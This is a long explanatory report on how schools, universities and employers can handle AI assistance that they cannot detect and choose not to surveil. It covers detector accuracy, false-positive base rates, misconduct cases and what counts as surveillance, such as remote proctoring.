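# How institutions can respond to AI use they cannot detect and will not put under surveillance

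## The problem and its two assumptions

Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT can write essays, reports and computer programs. Schools, universities and employers often cannot tell whether a person wrote the work they receive, and many refuse to watch people closely enough to find out. They must still mark essays, award degrees, hire applicants and take responsibility for documents that carry their name. Researchers in educational assessment began studying the problem soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and by 2026 it also affected a good deal of ordinary office work. The problem involves AI assistance of every kind, meaning any contribution by an AI system to a piece of work, from suggesting an idea to writing the whole.

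A history lecturer might set a 1,500-word essay on the causes of the First World War, due in two weeks. One student might do the reading and write every sentence herself. Another might ask a chatbot to explain the alliance system, suggest an outline and criticise her draft. A third might give it the question and two of her old essays, ask for an essay in the same style, and hand in the result unread. The lecturer could receive the same competent essay in each case, because the text doesn't show how it was written. A chatbot can copy a student's writing habits, including her punctuation errors, and a student who reads chatbot prose every evening may well pick up its habits.

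Some students disguise AI text by hand. Common Sense Media interviewed 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 17 for *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) and found that 70% use AI for schoolwork. Of the teenagers who use AI, 25% use its answer unchanged and 31% rewrite it to sound like themselves.

This report makes two assumptions. The first is that AI use is undetectable, meaning that nobody can establish it from the finished work with enough certainty to act against a person. The second is that the institution has ruled out surveillance. Surveillance here is any recording or tracking of how a person works, except open observation for a short time that both sides agreed to in advance. Software that logs every keystroke of a take-home essay counts as surveillance, but an invigilated exam does not.

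Both assumptions are matters of degree. Crude copying is sometimes easy to spot. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (Akbar, Challen and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop of about seventy computing educators, one of whom had asked a student which key produced the emoji in a piece of submitted code. The student had no answer. But a student who asks a chatbot to explain a concept and then writes the essay alone leaves no evidence in the text. Detection software can identify some of the cases in between, but its error rates make it poor evidence against any one person. The evidence an institution needs also depends on what it wants to do, since a hunch that justifies a friendly conversation is far from enough for a misconduct hearing.

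Surveillance can be more or less intrusive. A student may volunteer the version history of a document, a university may require everyone to write in an editor that keeps such a history, and a proctoring company may film the student's bedroom. Most institutions would accept some of these measures but not all. Even all of them together would miss some AI use, because a student can retype an AI-written essay from a phone that the software doesn't monitor.

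### How common AI assistance is

The most detailed recent figures on students come from the United Kingdom. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026), published by the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank, reports a December 2025 poll of 1,054 full-time undergraduates by the polling firm Savanta. Ninety-five per cent had used AI, and 94% had used it to help with assessed work, up from 89% a year earlier and just over half in 2024.

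These numbers do not measure cheating, since many universities now permit or even require some AI use. Sixty-one per cent of students had used AI to explain concepts and 49% to summarise an article, while 25% had put AI text into assessed work after editing it. Only 12% had put it in unedited, though that was up from 8% in 2025 and 3% in 2024. The most common uses leave the least trace in the essay, so even a detector that identified pasted text perfectly would miss most of the help students get from AI.

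All of this rests on what students admit, and self-reports may mislead. *Impacts of AI in Higher Education* (Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, 2026) found that American undergraduates report far more misuse by their peers than by themselves. The national sample was 1,003 students, according to Dartmouth (2026), which funded the survey. *Students Say They Don't Use AI in Harmful Ways, but Peers Do* (Whitford, 2026) reports that a minority admit to uses such as writing essays or solving problem sets with AI, yet most know someone who does it. Students may be hiding their own conduct, or they may all know the same few conspicuous offenders, in which case they could be answering both questions honestly. The survey cannot separate these explanations, and an institution that cannot detect AI use has no independent count to check them against.

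AI use at work is lower but no longer marginal. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 53% of American employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year as of August 2026, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily. Daily use was higher in technology (44%), finance (29%) and professional services (24%) than in other industries (8% to 17%). The student and employee surveys use different questions, so the gap between 95% and 53% is only a rough guide to the difference in use.

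### Provenance and validity

Most of the early response to AI in education focused on whether a human had produced the work. This is a question about provenance, the record of where a piece of work came from and how it was made. Ansari (2026), in *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence*, calls it the forensic question and proposes asking instead what an assessment is meant to establish about the student and whether it still does so when AI is available. That is a question of validity, the degree to which a result supports the conclusion drawn from it, such as "this student can do statistics". In *When Students Use AI*, a preprint on assessment design, the test is likewise whether scores still support the interpretations and decisions assessors want to make.

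The two questions can have opposite answers. An essay that a student bought from a human ghostwriter would pass a perfect AI detector but show nothing about what the student understands. Conversely, one participant in the workshop that Akbar and colleagues describe had a student whose code was clearly AI's work but who showed that they understood it by answering every question about it. The participant felt that the grade should be lower but could not explain why.

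A randomised trial that Ansari cites, with nearly 1,000 secondary-school mathematics students in Türkiye, found a more worrying gap between practice and exam performance. Students with unguided access to GPT-4, a 2023 model, did 48% better in practice than a control group, then scored about 17% lower on an unaided exam in the same session. A teacher who looked only at the practice work would have concluded that the AI group was ahead. Another group, whose AI tutor had built-in restrictions, gained in practice without the later drop, so the harm came from a particular way of using AI. The problem for validity is that the practice scores were misleading, and they would have been just as misleading if every student had openly declared their AI use.

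Whether a result is valid depends on the claim it has to support, and different tasks support different claims. Ansari sorts tasks by the role they give AI.

| Place of AI | Typical task | What a good result can establish |
|---|---|---|
| None | Invigilated exam, oral exam, observed practical | What the student can do unaided |
| Limited | Task with a list of permitted uses | A human capability with constrained help |
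| Unrestricted | Essay, report, project | The quality of work the student produces with available tools |
| Compulsory | Critique of an AI answer | Ability to use, question and evaluate AI |
| Mixed | Open task followed by an oral defence | Quality of the work, plus the student's own understanding |

A problem arises when a university sets a task from one row and reports the result as if the task came from another. The history essay belongs in the unrestricted row, whatever its instructions, because the lecturer cannot keep AI out. In practice it is an open task, meaning unsupervised work in which any AI assistance is allowed or assumed. A university that presents the essay's mark on a transcript as proof of unaided writing claims more than the essay can support.

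### Validity before cheating

Dawson, Bearman and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for putting validity first in *Validity matters more than cheating*, a conceptual article. They start by asking why cheating is wrong. A common answer is that it gives the cheat an unfair advantage. Following an earlier paper by Bouville, they reply that this treats education as a race. In a standards-based system, where examiners compare each student with fixed learning outcomes, one student's unearned high mark should not lower anybody else's. Another answer is that cheats damage their own learning, but students who take part-time jobs or spend their evenings on a hobby may do the same, and universities do not punish them for it.

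The remaining harm is to validity. When a student cheats, the university certifies that she can do something she has never shown she can do. An exam format that shuts out a disabled student also gives a false result, and no one has shown that cheating is the more serious problem. Dawson and colleagues therefore treat cheating as part of the larger task of finding out what graduates can do.

It follows that AI use is unacceptable only where it threatens validity. An assessment that depends on students avoiding AI but cannot stop them from using it is a poor basis for high-stakes decisions, and the fault lies with the assessment. If a student breaks the conditions and the examiner finds out, withholding credit for the affected part is "simply assessment, not punishment", because the examiner has no evidence of the ability in question. Detection software might catch some offenders but also do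 harm by giving examiners false confidence in every essay it lets through.

Dawson and colleagues treat validity as a claim that an institution must support with a chain of evidence from various assessments at various times, so no single test has to be secure. This is the most useful part of the article for an institution that cannot detect AI use, because it can leave some work unpoliced as long as other evidence supports the claim.

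### The objection from fairness

Students tend to talk about fairness. Stephenson and Armstrong quote one who complained about classmates using AI for their essays: "They're scoring higher for not even doing their own work, it's not fair." *Navigating the Ethical and Societal Impacts of Generative AI in Higher Computing* (2025), a review of computing education, also notes that students who use AI dishonestly may get better results than peers who work alone. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon conclude from their survey that cheating with AI has made graded out-of-class work increasingly unfair.

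An unearned mark can harm other students even under standards-based marking, where it does not affect anyone else's mark. Graduate programmes and employers read grades as signals, as the educators at the computing workshop pointed out. When an employer with ten places uses grades to rank a hundred applicants, an unearned mark can take a place from someone else. Dawson and colleagues concede that students who graduate without the required abilities devalue their peers' degrees.

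Much of this unfairness is itself a failure of validity, because a dishonest student would gain nothing if marks tracked ability. But some unfairness can remain even when marks are accurate. Suppose the student who understood her AI-written code had taken a course that banned AI. Her mark might describe her understanding accurately, but classmates who obeyed the ban would have spent many more hours reaching the same level. The workshop's answer was that it depends on whether the course allowed AI. If it did, students deserve credit for using AI well, and if it didn't, they should be penalised for breaking the rule. This is sensible, but the penalty can only be applied if someone knows that the rule was broken.

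So fairness matters separately, and an institution without detection or surveillance has limited ways to enforce it case by case. It can reduce the rewards for breaking rules by basing important marks on evidence that hidden AI use cannot alter. It can also stop imposing restrictions whose main effect is to burden the students who comply. Heavy policing creates unfairness of its own. Several students told HEPI they feared false accusations, including one who had never used AI to write an assignment.

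### Why work differs from school

A lecturer who assigns an essay on the causes of the First World War wants to learn what each student understands and can do. An employer who asks an analyst for a market report generally wants the report itself, and may care little how the analyst produced it if it is accurate and on time. AI assistance that improves a piece of work can therefore also make it useless as evidence of its author's ability.

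Workplaces and educational institutions accordingly differ in their attitudes to help. Dawson and colleagues observe that most workplaces encourage collaboration and value employees who seek feedback, while students often hear that collaborating or seeking feedback may be cheating. Gallup finds that, in organisations that have adopted AI, employees who strongly agree that their manager supports its use are 1.7 times as likely to use it frequently. A little over a third of British undergraduates agree that their institution encourages them to use AI, and about as many disagree.

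The contrast has exceptions in both directions. Employers use take-home tests to judge job applicants, and managers use junior employees' work to judge whether they are ready for promotion. In both cases the work is evidence about a person, as a student's essay is. Employers may also care how work was produced for reasons unrelated to ability, for example because a worker has pasted confidential data into a chatbot, and some of their staff hide their AI use. Universities also run projects for outside clients who want the product itself. Even then, as Akbar and colleagues record, a client's satisfaction does not show that the students understood what they delivered.

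### What remains

Several responses are still open to an institution that can neither detect AI use nor accept surveillance:

- Rules state which kinds of AI assistance a task permits, even where nobody can check that people follow them.
- Disclosure relies on people's own statements of whether and how they used AI.
- Redesigned tasks may build AI into the work or add friction, a design feature that makes AI less useful for as long as models remain weak at the task.
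- Process evidence consists of the drafts, notes, logs and reflections that people offer to show how they worked.
- Supervised assessments, such as invigilated exams, orals and observed practicals, provide assurance, which is direct evidence of what a person understands or can do.
- Answerability makes a person responsible for a piece of work and its errors, whoever or whatever produced it.
- Watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that a model puts into its output, and provenance records can identify some material when the makers of AI systems and the people who handle files cooperate.

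## How far AI use can be detected

None of these responses would matter much if a university could use a program to find out who wrote each essay. Several companies sell programs that they say can do roughly this, and the best have improved a great deal since 2023. So the first assumption, that AI use is undetectable, needs a proper test.

A detector gives a text a score, and its user chooses a threshold above which to treat the text as AI-written. *It's starting to look like we'll never come up with a good...* (Tewari, 2025) describes two common methods. Some developers train a classifier on large collections of human and AI text, much as engineers train a spam filter. Others measure how predictable the text is, since a language model tends to choose words it rates as probable. Either kind of detector can wrongly flag human work (a false positive) or let AI work through (a miss). Raising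 the threshold reduces false positives but increases misses.

### A ceiling on accuracy

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar et al., 2023) proves a limit on how well any detector can do. It measures accuracy by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of AI texts caught against the share of human texts wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human text. Guessing has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect detector has 1.

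The ceiling depends on how far human and AI writing overlap. Imagine a list of every possible essay with two probabilities beside each, the chance that a human source produces exactly that essay and the chance that an AI source does. The total variation distance, or TV, is half the sum of the gaps between the two columns. It is 0 if the columns are identical and 1 if no essay could come from both sources. The theorem is:

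AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The formula holds because, at any threshold, the share of AI texts caught can exceed the share of human texts wrongly flagged by at most TV. The curve therefore cannot rise above the false positive rate plus TV, or above 1, and the area under that limit is the formula's right-hand side.

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI writing is 0.1, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, which is little better than guessing. If TV is 0.2, it is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. Detection is less useful in practice than these figures suggest, because an institution can tolerate only a few false positives. At a false positive rate of 1%, a detector could catch at most 11% of AI essays if TV is 0.1, and 21% if TV is 0.2.

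Nobody can calculate TV directly for real essays, because there are far too many possible essays. Sadasivan and colleagues expect TV to shrink as models improve. They compared web text with the output of GPT-2, an early language model that came in four sizes, and estimated a smaller TV for the larger versions. This is weak evidence about current chatbots. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and only continued the text it received, whereas companies now train their models to answer in a particular manner, which may make their prose easier to recognise.

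The formula also gives a lower bound on TV. If a detector catches 98% of the AI passages in a test and flags none of the human ones, TV must be about 0.98 or higher for texts of that sort. The theorem therefore allows excellent detection for some texts. Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that human prose has no single distribution. A schoolchild in an exam and a scientist writing carefully in a second language produce very different text, and so do different models with different prompts, so a detector can separate one pair of sources almost perfectly and do badly on another.

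### Many samples from one source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that the ceiling applies to one sample at a time. If an investigator has many independent samples and knows that they all come from the same source, either human or machine, the distance between the two possible collections grows towards 1 as the number of samples rises, provided TV for a single sample is not zero. The number of samples needed is proportional to 1/TV², so a TV of 0.1 requires about four times as many as a TV of 0.2. In one of their experiments, giving a simple classifier two passages from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 73% to 97%. Sentences can also serve as samples, which is why detectors do better on long texts, although sentences on the same topic add less than independent ones would.

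The two results don't conflict, and the practical question is who has many samples from one source. Chakraborty and colleagues have in mind a social media account with a long history of posts. A website that suspects one seller of writing hundreds of fake reviews also has many samples. A university that only wants to estimate what share of a year's essays contain AI text is in a somewhat similar position, because it can correct the total for known error rates without deciding any single case.

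A lecturer with one 1,500-word essay, or an employer with one covering letter, does not have many samples from a single source. The lecturer could collect everything the student has submitted in three years, but the student may have written some of it alone, polished some with a chatbot and pasted in the rest. The samples would then come from more than one source.

The theorem assumes that the distribution of human text is known, so it leaves out another danger of pooling. Suppose a student writes every essay unaided but uses a narrow, predictable vocabulary because English is her second language. Ten of her essays would resemble AI text for the same reason, and combining them would increase a detector's confidence in the false conclusion that she used AI.

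### What the accuracy tests found

In an early study, *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* (2023), Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues tested twelve public tools and two commercial systems and judged them "neither accurate nor reliable". The tools tended to classify AI text as human-written.

In the same year, Liang and colleagues tested how often detectors flag human writing as AI-generated. As Schnell recounts, they ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English proficiency test. The average false positive rate was 61.3%. All seven detectors flagged 18 of the essays, and at least one flagged 89. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%. The detectors treated predictable text as a sign of AI, so the AI edits made the essays look more human by making the wording less predictable.

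Newer commercial detectors do far better. For *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés, and had four leading models write a counterpart to each. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of the same three commercial products on 495 passages of about 500 words that 99 published authors wrote before 2022. It also had three newer models write on matching topics, once from a basic prompt and once imitating the author's style.

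| Test | Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | Ordinary AI texts missed | Style-imitating AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% | not tested |
| Jabarian and Imas | GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | not tested |
| Jabarian and Imas | Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37% | not tested |
| Epoch AI | Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Epoch AI | GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% |
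| Epoch AI | Originality.ai | 4% | under 1% | 18% |

(The figures from Jabarian and Imas are for a threshold of 0.5, and the ranges cover the four models.)

By a standard statistical rule of thumb, a detector with no false positives in 495 independent passages could still have a true false positive rate of up to about 0.6%. Epoch AI took five passages from each author, so its passages are not fully independent and the limit may be higher. Neither test included student essays, and both used only texts that were wholly human or wholly AI, the easiest kind to classify.

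The accuracy of detection depends heavily on the choice of product. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, obtained 135,389 manuscripts by non-native writers from an editing company, each with a version corrected by a professional editor. On the manuscripts from before ChatGPT, 13 freely available detectors had false positive rates ranging from 0% to 100%. Human editing lowered one detector's false positive rate from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised another's from 19.9% to 27.3%. Some of the free tools were very accurate, but a lecturer who picks one from a web search cannot tell which.

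Turnitin supplies many universities and is involved in most of the published disputes, but neither Jabarian and Imas nor Epoch AI tested it. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) gives Turnitin's own false positive rates, which are below 1% for whole documents and below 4% for single sentences.

### The case for using detectors

Defenders of AI detection can fairly complain that critics still quote results from 2023. Jabarian and Imas call the earlier independent studies out of date, and their own figures support this for the commercial products they tested. Chicago Booth, the business school where both work, presents their research as evidence that detectors are viable and as a method that schools and employers could use.

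A university can set a "policy cap", the highest false positive rate it will accept, and tune each detector to stay under it. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram could meet a cap of 0.5% with almost no loss of accuracy, and that even at a cap of 0.01% it missed only about 1% of the text from most models. Pangram cost about two cents for each AI passage it correctly flagged. An institution worried about false accusations can choose a very strict cap and accept that it will miss more AI text.

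The evidence of bias is also more mixed than the TOEFL study suggests. Schnell cites work by Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors for essays from the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study. The detectors separated human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly, and the study found no disadvantage for non-native writers. A university with many old essays on its own assignments might hope to do something similar.

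A well-tested detector with a published error rate might also be fairer than a lecturer's hunch. If a university bans detectors, its lecturers will still suspect students of using AI, and they will judge by their own impression of the prose. Nobody has measured how often those impressions are wrong, and they may carry prejudices that nobody has checked for. Tewari notes that people who use AI writing tools heavily can be very good at spotting AI text, but most markers lack that skill, and markers often miss AI work in real coursework.

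I find this case strong for text that a student pastes in from a chatbot without trying to hide it, but much weaker once the student makes some effort to. Epoch AI's detectors missed between 24% and 29% of scientific passages in an imitated style. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues put AI-written abstracts through a commercial rewriting tool, after which Pangram and GPTZero caught fewer than 4% of them. In an earlier test by Jabarian and Imas with a different rewriting tool, Pangram held up well but GPTZero missed about half the passages. Results like these depend on which detector is tested against which rewriting tool, and when. FICS Research's *Commercial AI Text Detectors Lack Robustness for High-Stakes Environments* (2026) summarises a study by a cybersecurity group at the University of Florida, which found that a simple change to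 the language model made commercial detectors almost useless. Patrick Traynor, a co-author of the study, concluded, "We really can't use them to adjudicate these decisions."

Jabarian and Imas expect an arms race and recommend regular public audits. Some universities have instead dropped or restricted AI detection. Washington State University cancelled its contract for Turnitin's AI detection in February 2026. Davis (2026), in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, told its instructors that the decision aligned the university with institutions such as Berkeley and Colorado State, which had banned the tool in misconduct cases.

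### Why a low error rate can still accuse many people

A detector's false positive rate is the share of honest students' essays that it flags. A misconduct panel needs to know what share of the flagged students are honest, which also depends on how many students used AI.

If AI wrote 300 of 1,000 essays, a detector that catches 80% of AI essays flags 240 and misses 60. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 7 of the 700 human essays, so 7 of the 247 accused students are innocent. If the rate is 10%, it flags 70 human essays, and 70 of the 310 accused are innocent. In a course where AI wrote only 50 of the 1,000 essays, a much larger share of the accused would be innocent.

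| AI-written essays in 1,000 | False positive rate | AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Innocent share of those accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 240 | 7 | 3% |
| 300 | 10% | 240 | 70 | 23% |
| 50 | 1% | 40 | about 10 | 19% |
| 50 | 10% | 40 | 95 | 70% |

The detector is equally good in the first and third rows. Schnell gives a starker example, a detector that is right 95% of the time on both human and AI essays. If only 1% of essays are AI-written, a flagged essay has about a 16% chance of being one of them. If half are, the chance is 95%. A lecturer who has no other way to detect AI use doesn't know what share of her students' essays are AI-written, and students' own reports may be inaccurate.

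A 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag 223,500 of 22.35 million first-year college essays, according to a teaching centre's estimate repeated on a City University of New York page on reflective practice. At that rate, an honest student who submits 40 essays during a degree would have about a one in three chance of being wrongly flagged at least once, if errors fell at random. But errors probably fall repeatedly on students whose natural style resembles AI prose, while most of their classmates are never flagged.

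### Wording is only part of AI assistance

All these tests concern wording. A student who asks a chatbot for a thesis, an outline and the three best objections, and then writes every sentence herself, has handed over most of the thinking, but her essay contains no AI text. A detector may well flag another student who spent two weeks working out his own argument and then had a chatbot smooth his English.

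Karr and colleagues measured the risk to students who use AI honestly for editing, with published research abstracts as a stand-in for student work. On 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, Pangram and GPTZero made no false positives. The researchers then had a model rewrite each abstract to improve the prose, without seeing the rest of the article. Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten versions and GPTZero 38%. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80% and 49%. The researchers told the model to make real changes, so the editing went beyond correcting grammar, and some universities would forbid it. Even so, they conclude that honestly using AI for editing carries a higher risk of punishment than submitting AI text disguised by a rewriting tool.

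Pangram flagged 15% of the recent abstracts before any rewriting, with rates of 27% in theology and 2% in chemistry. Theologians may use more AI, or their prose may look more like AI text. Nobody can tell which without a record of how the abstracts were written. As AI assistance spreads, fewer recent texts are certain to be human, so false positive rates become harder to measure on current writing.

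Schnell argues that the label "AI-written" is unclear. It could mean that a model produced some of the words, most of them, the first draft or the main idea, and a text can meet one of these definitions but not the others. When he wrote his own paper, for example, GPT-5.6 Pro suggested the early structure, found candidate literature and drafted some passages. He then rewrote most sections and took responsibility for the result. A single detection score could not describe that history, which he could report only because he had kept track of it.

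The assumption that AI use is undetectable holds almost completely for ideas, structure and feedback, holds for much edited and disguised text, and is doubtful for long passages pasted in unchanged. Students in the HEPI survey reported using AI far more commonly to explain concepts than to produce text to paste in. *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026) reports that research for the Office for Students, England's university regulator, concluded that students can frequently use AI "in ways that cannot be reliably detected". The research rests on the views of 244 staff and 91 students, and Goldbach has an interest in its conclusion because his company sells software that records the writing process.

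### From a score to a finding of misconduct

An instructor who reads "98% AI-generated" on a screen will probably take it as a 98% chance that the student cheated. Schnell lists other things the number may mean, such as the share of sentences that look like AI text or the model's raw score on an arbitrary scale. Even a true probability would apply only to the text. To punish someone, a panel needs separate evidence for each step from "this resembles AI text" to "AI produced this", then to "this student used AI", and finally to "this use broke the rules".

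The usual standard of proof in these cases is the balance of probability, meaning that misconduct is more likely than not. In the first row of the table above, 240 of the 247 flagged essays are AI-written, which is 97%. That figure describes the whole group, but a panel judges one student and may know more about them. If the student belongs to a group with a false positive rate of 61%, the rate for the TOEFL essays in 2023, the detector would flag 429 of 700 human essays, and the chance that a flagged essay is AI-written would drop to 36%. Current rates are probably much lower, but a panel rarely knows the rate for students like the one in front of it. Drafts and notes can change the probability again.

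The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the student ombudsman for England and Wales, takes a similar position. Its *Casework note* puts the burden of proof on the university, so students do not have to disprove a charge. Under the note, panels should understand the strengths and limits of detection software, weigh its results against other evidence, and consider whether a student's disability or having a first language other than English has affected their suspicions.

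The OIA's published cases show how universities can mishandle suspected AI use. In one case in *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), a panel gave an autistic student zero for an essay because it believed large sections were AI text. Detection software had flagged an earlier essay by the student, and the university had accepted then that the student had not used AI. The panel compared the new essay with the student's other work but did not share all of that evidence, and it did not properly consider the student's plans and notes. The OIA upheld the student's complaint, and when the university reconsidered the case it found no misconduct.

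Language was at issue in two other cases. The OIA upheld a complaint from an international student who had used Grammarly, a writing assistant, believing the rules allowed it. The student had struggled to recall the work in an oral examination held long after submission. *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) describes a student whose first language was not English and who told a panel about searching Google for synonyms. The panel treated this as a confession to paraphrasing with AI. The OIA partly upheld the student's complaint and found that the university had never considered whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native speakers.

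American courts have begun to hear similar disputes. In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), a New York trial judge considered the case of Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student whose history essay had received a Turnitin AI score of 100%. Newby denied using AI, and his parents ran the essay through two other detectors, which gave it a 0% chance of being AI-written. Adelphi University found him responsible and sent him to a plagiarism workshop. His professor then wrote that he had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision, and advised Newby to object. The officer who had found Newby responsible also rejected his appeal.

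The judge annulled the finding and ordered the university to clear Newby's record. She held that the professor's email undermined the charge, that the university had ignored the two other detector results, that it had denied Newby an adviser, and that an appeal to the same officer was not a real appeal. She did not decide whether Turnitin is reliable or whether Newby had written the essay unaided. A university with better procedures might have won with the same detector score.

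Students also win appeals without going to court. Wallace (2026), in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*, reports that a student at the University of Houston-Downtown had an F overturned in October 2026 after being accused of submitting AI-generated work. Such reports cannot show how often accusations are wrong. The OIA says it still receives few complaints about AI, and that students given light penalties may be less likely to complain.

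Some findings of AI use survive a challenge, and in those cases the evidence goes beyond a detector score. The OIA rejected a complaint from a student who had failed to declare AI use on the university's form and then told examiners that AI had helped write their dissertation. *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master's programme* (Ali, 2026) reports that a court in Dubai upheld a student's dismissal over an AI-written thesis that also contained fabricated references. A university can check whether a reference exists, and it can penalise a false one without knowing who or what made it up.

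## What counts as surveillance and why institutions exclude it

An institution that cannot tell who wrote a finished essay could watch the student write it. An invigilator can walk around an exam hall, a webcam can film a student in a bedroom, and a program on a company laptop can log every key an employee presses. Most people accept the invigilator, but many object strongly to the webcam and the logging program. A definition of surveillance should explain that difference using features that anyone can check.

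### Five features

Observation can be brief or continuous, open or hidden, and can take place in an institution's rooms or in somebody's home. The observer may keep a recording or only watch. The people observed may have agreed to it in advance, or the institution may have imposed it.

Watching a person work briefly, openly and with their agreement is not surveillance, but recording how they work is, even for only an hour. Where it happens mainly affects how serious the intrusion is.

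| Practice | Duration | Usual place | What the institution records | Surveillance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invigilator in a hall | The exam | Institution | Notes of any incident | No |
| Oral exam | Minutes | Institution or video call | At most, the answers | No |
| Lockdown browser in a supervised hall | The exam | Institution | Little, since it mainly blocks other programs | No, but close to the line |
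| Remote proctoring with webcam and room scan | The exam | Home | Video, sound and automated alerts | Yes |
| Compulsory capture of keystrokes or version history | Days or weeks | Wherever the person writes | Every change to the text | Yes |
| Employee-monitoring software | The working day | Office or home | Keystrokes, screenshots or websites, depending on the product | Yes |

Some cases are less clear. An audio recording of an oral exam preserves the answers, much as an exam script does, and reveals little else about how the student works. A student who keeps her own drafts and later chooses to show them is not under surveillance. A lockdown browser restricts students by preventing them from opening other programs during a test, but it becomes part of a surveillance system if the institution adds a companion program, which the same vendor may sell, that films students and flags suspicious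 behaviour.

Agreement is the hardest feature to check. A student who must pass chemistry to graduate can hardly refuse the exam. Benne, in *The Constitution and Online Exams*, argues that courts should consider the unequal power of teachers and students and require that a student knew of the right to refuse. Few compulsory exams could meet a standard of free individual consent. A weaker but workable standard is that people learn the terms before they commit to the course or job, and that they or their representatives have a say in those terms.

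### How remote proctoring works

Remote proctoring is the supervision of an exam over the internet. In *Ogletree v. Cleveland State University*, a lawsuit against a public university in Ohio, Judge Calabrese (2022) describes how it worked there. A student first held an ID card next to their face. A human proctor or a program then told the student to turn the camera around the room, a step known as a room scan. Other students taking the test could see the scan.

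Software then monitors the exam itself. According to *Court Blocks AI-Assisted Proctoring*, the program Honorlock runs as a browser extension with access to the camera and microphone. It alerts a human proctor if it detects a phone, an open textbook, dimmed lighting, another person's face or a phrase such as "Hey Siri", or if the student looks away before answering. The company stores the video for a year. Central Alabama Community College's *Student Proctoring Guidelines* require students to keep their faces fully visible throughout, and a proctor may flag repeated glances off the screen.

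### Privacy and trust

Institutions that reject such methods rarely give their reasons in a formal policy. Of the 55 policy documents that Ansari coded, only one relied on locking down devices or preventing AI use, but 32 took no position on detection. The case for exclusion usually combines claims about privacy, trust, unequal harm and weak effectiveness.

The privacy claim is strongest in the home. Ogletree, the student in the Cleveland State case, lived with three relatives, who were all in the house during the exam, and the bedroom was the only suitable place to take it. Ogletree had told the testing office that confidential tax documents were out and that there was no time to put them away. The proctor later testified that she saw none. The concern extends well beyond this case. KQED's *Scanning students' rooms during remote tests is unconstitutional, judge rules* mentions a complaint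 that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, brought against five proctoring services in 2020.

Cleveland State had a serious reply: the scan took less than a minute and perhaps only ten seconds, the student chose the room and aimed the camera, and no other student had ever objected. *U.S. District Court Holds that Visual Room Scan Prior to Online Exam* (Zaccheo, 2022), a law firm's memo on the case, called the ruling against the university perplexing. But a short scan is only the beginning of a recorded exam, and students who never object may not know that they can. The better objection to the privacy claim is that it covers too little, since it gives no reason to remove an invigilator from a university hall and is weaker for an employee using a company computer in an office than for a student at home.

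The trust claim is that observing people implies distrust of them. Stanford's honour code, written by students in 1921, long rested on this idea. According to The Stanford Daily's *The Faculty Senate's motion to permit proctoring next academic year, explained* (2023), the university's website described the absence of proctors as a sign of the faculty's confidence in students' honour. When Princeton voted to bring proctors back in 2026, a 1969 graduate wrote that the policy implied "we expect Princeton students to cheat and perjure themselves".

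Many current students disagree. AACRAO's *Princeton introduces proctoring, changing century-old honor code* quotes the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who said that much of the demand for proctors came from students who thought there was too much cheating and could no longer enforce the code themselves. Students are also observed in exams without proctors, because the code obliges them to report one another. Another Princeton graduate wrote in a letter opposing the change that the students had always been the proctors. Trust is therefore a poor argument against an invigilator, who relieves students of the duty to report one another, but a much better one against software that runs all day on an employee's computer and puts every hour of ordinary work under suspicion.

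### Unequal harm

Proctoring software looks for signs that are more common among some honest students than others. A student in a crowded flat is more likely to have another face in the picture, and a student with a tic or an attention disorder may look away often. Higher Ed Dive reports accusations that vendors use facial recognition with a history of racial bias. *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (Yoder-Himes, Asif and colleagues, 2022) studied 357 American students and found that the software was more likely to flag those with darker skin for instructor review.

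Human proctors can misread behaviour too, and exam halls disadvantage some people. When Stanford's Graduate Student Council debated proctoring, one member asked how students with anxiety would cope with proctors "always in the room, walking and just watching" (The Stanford Daily, *GSC passes bill to allow proctoring, advocates improvements for graduate housing*, 2026). The university's Academic Integrity Working Group (AIWG) addressed part of the problem by telling proctors in its pilot guidelines that stretching or fidgeting alone should not raise suspicion.

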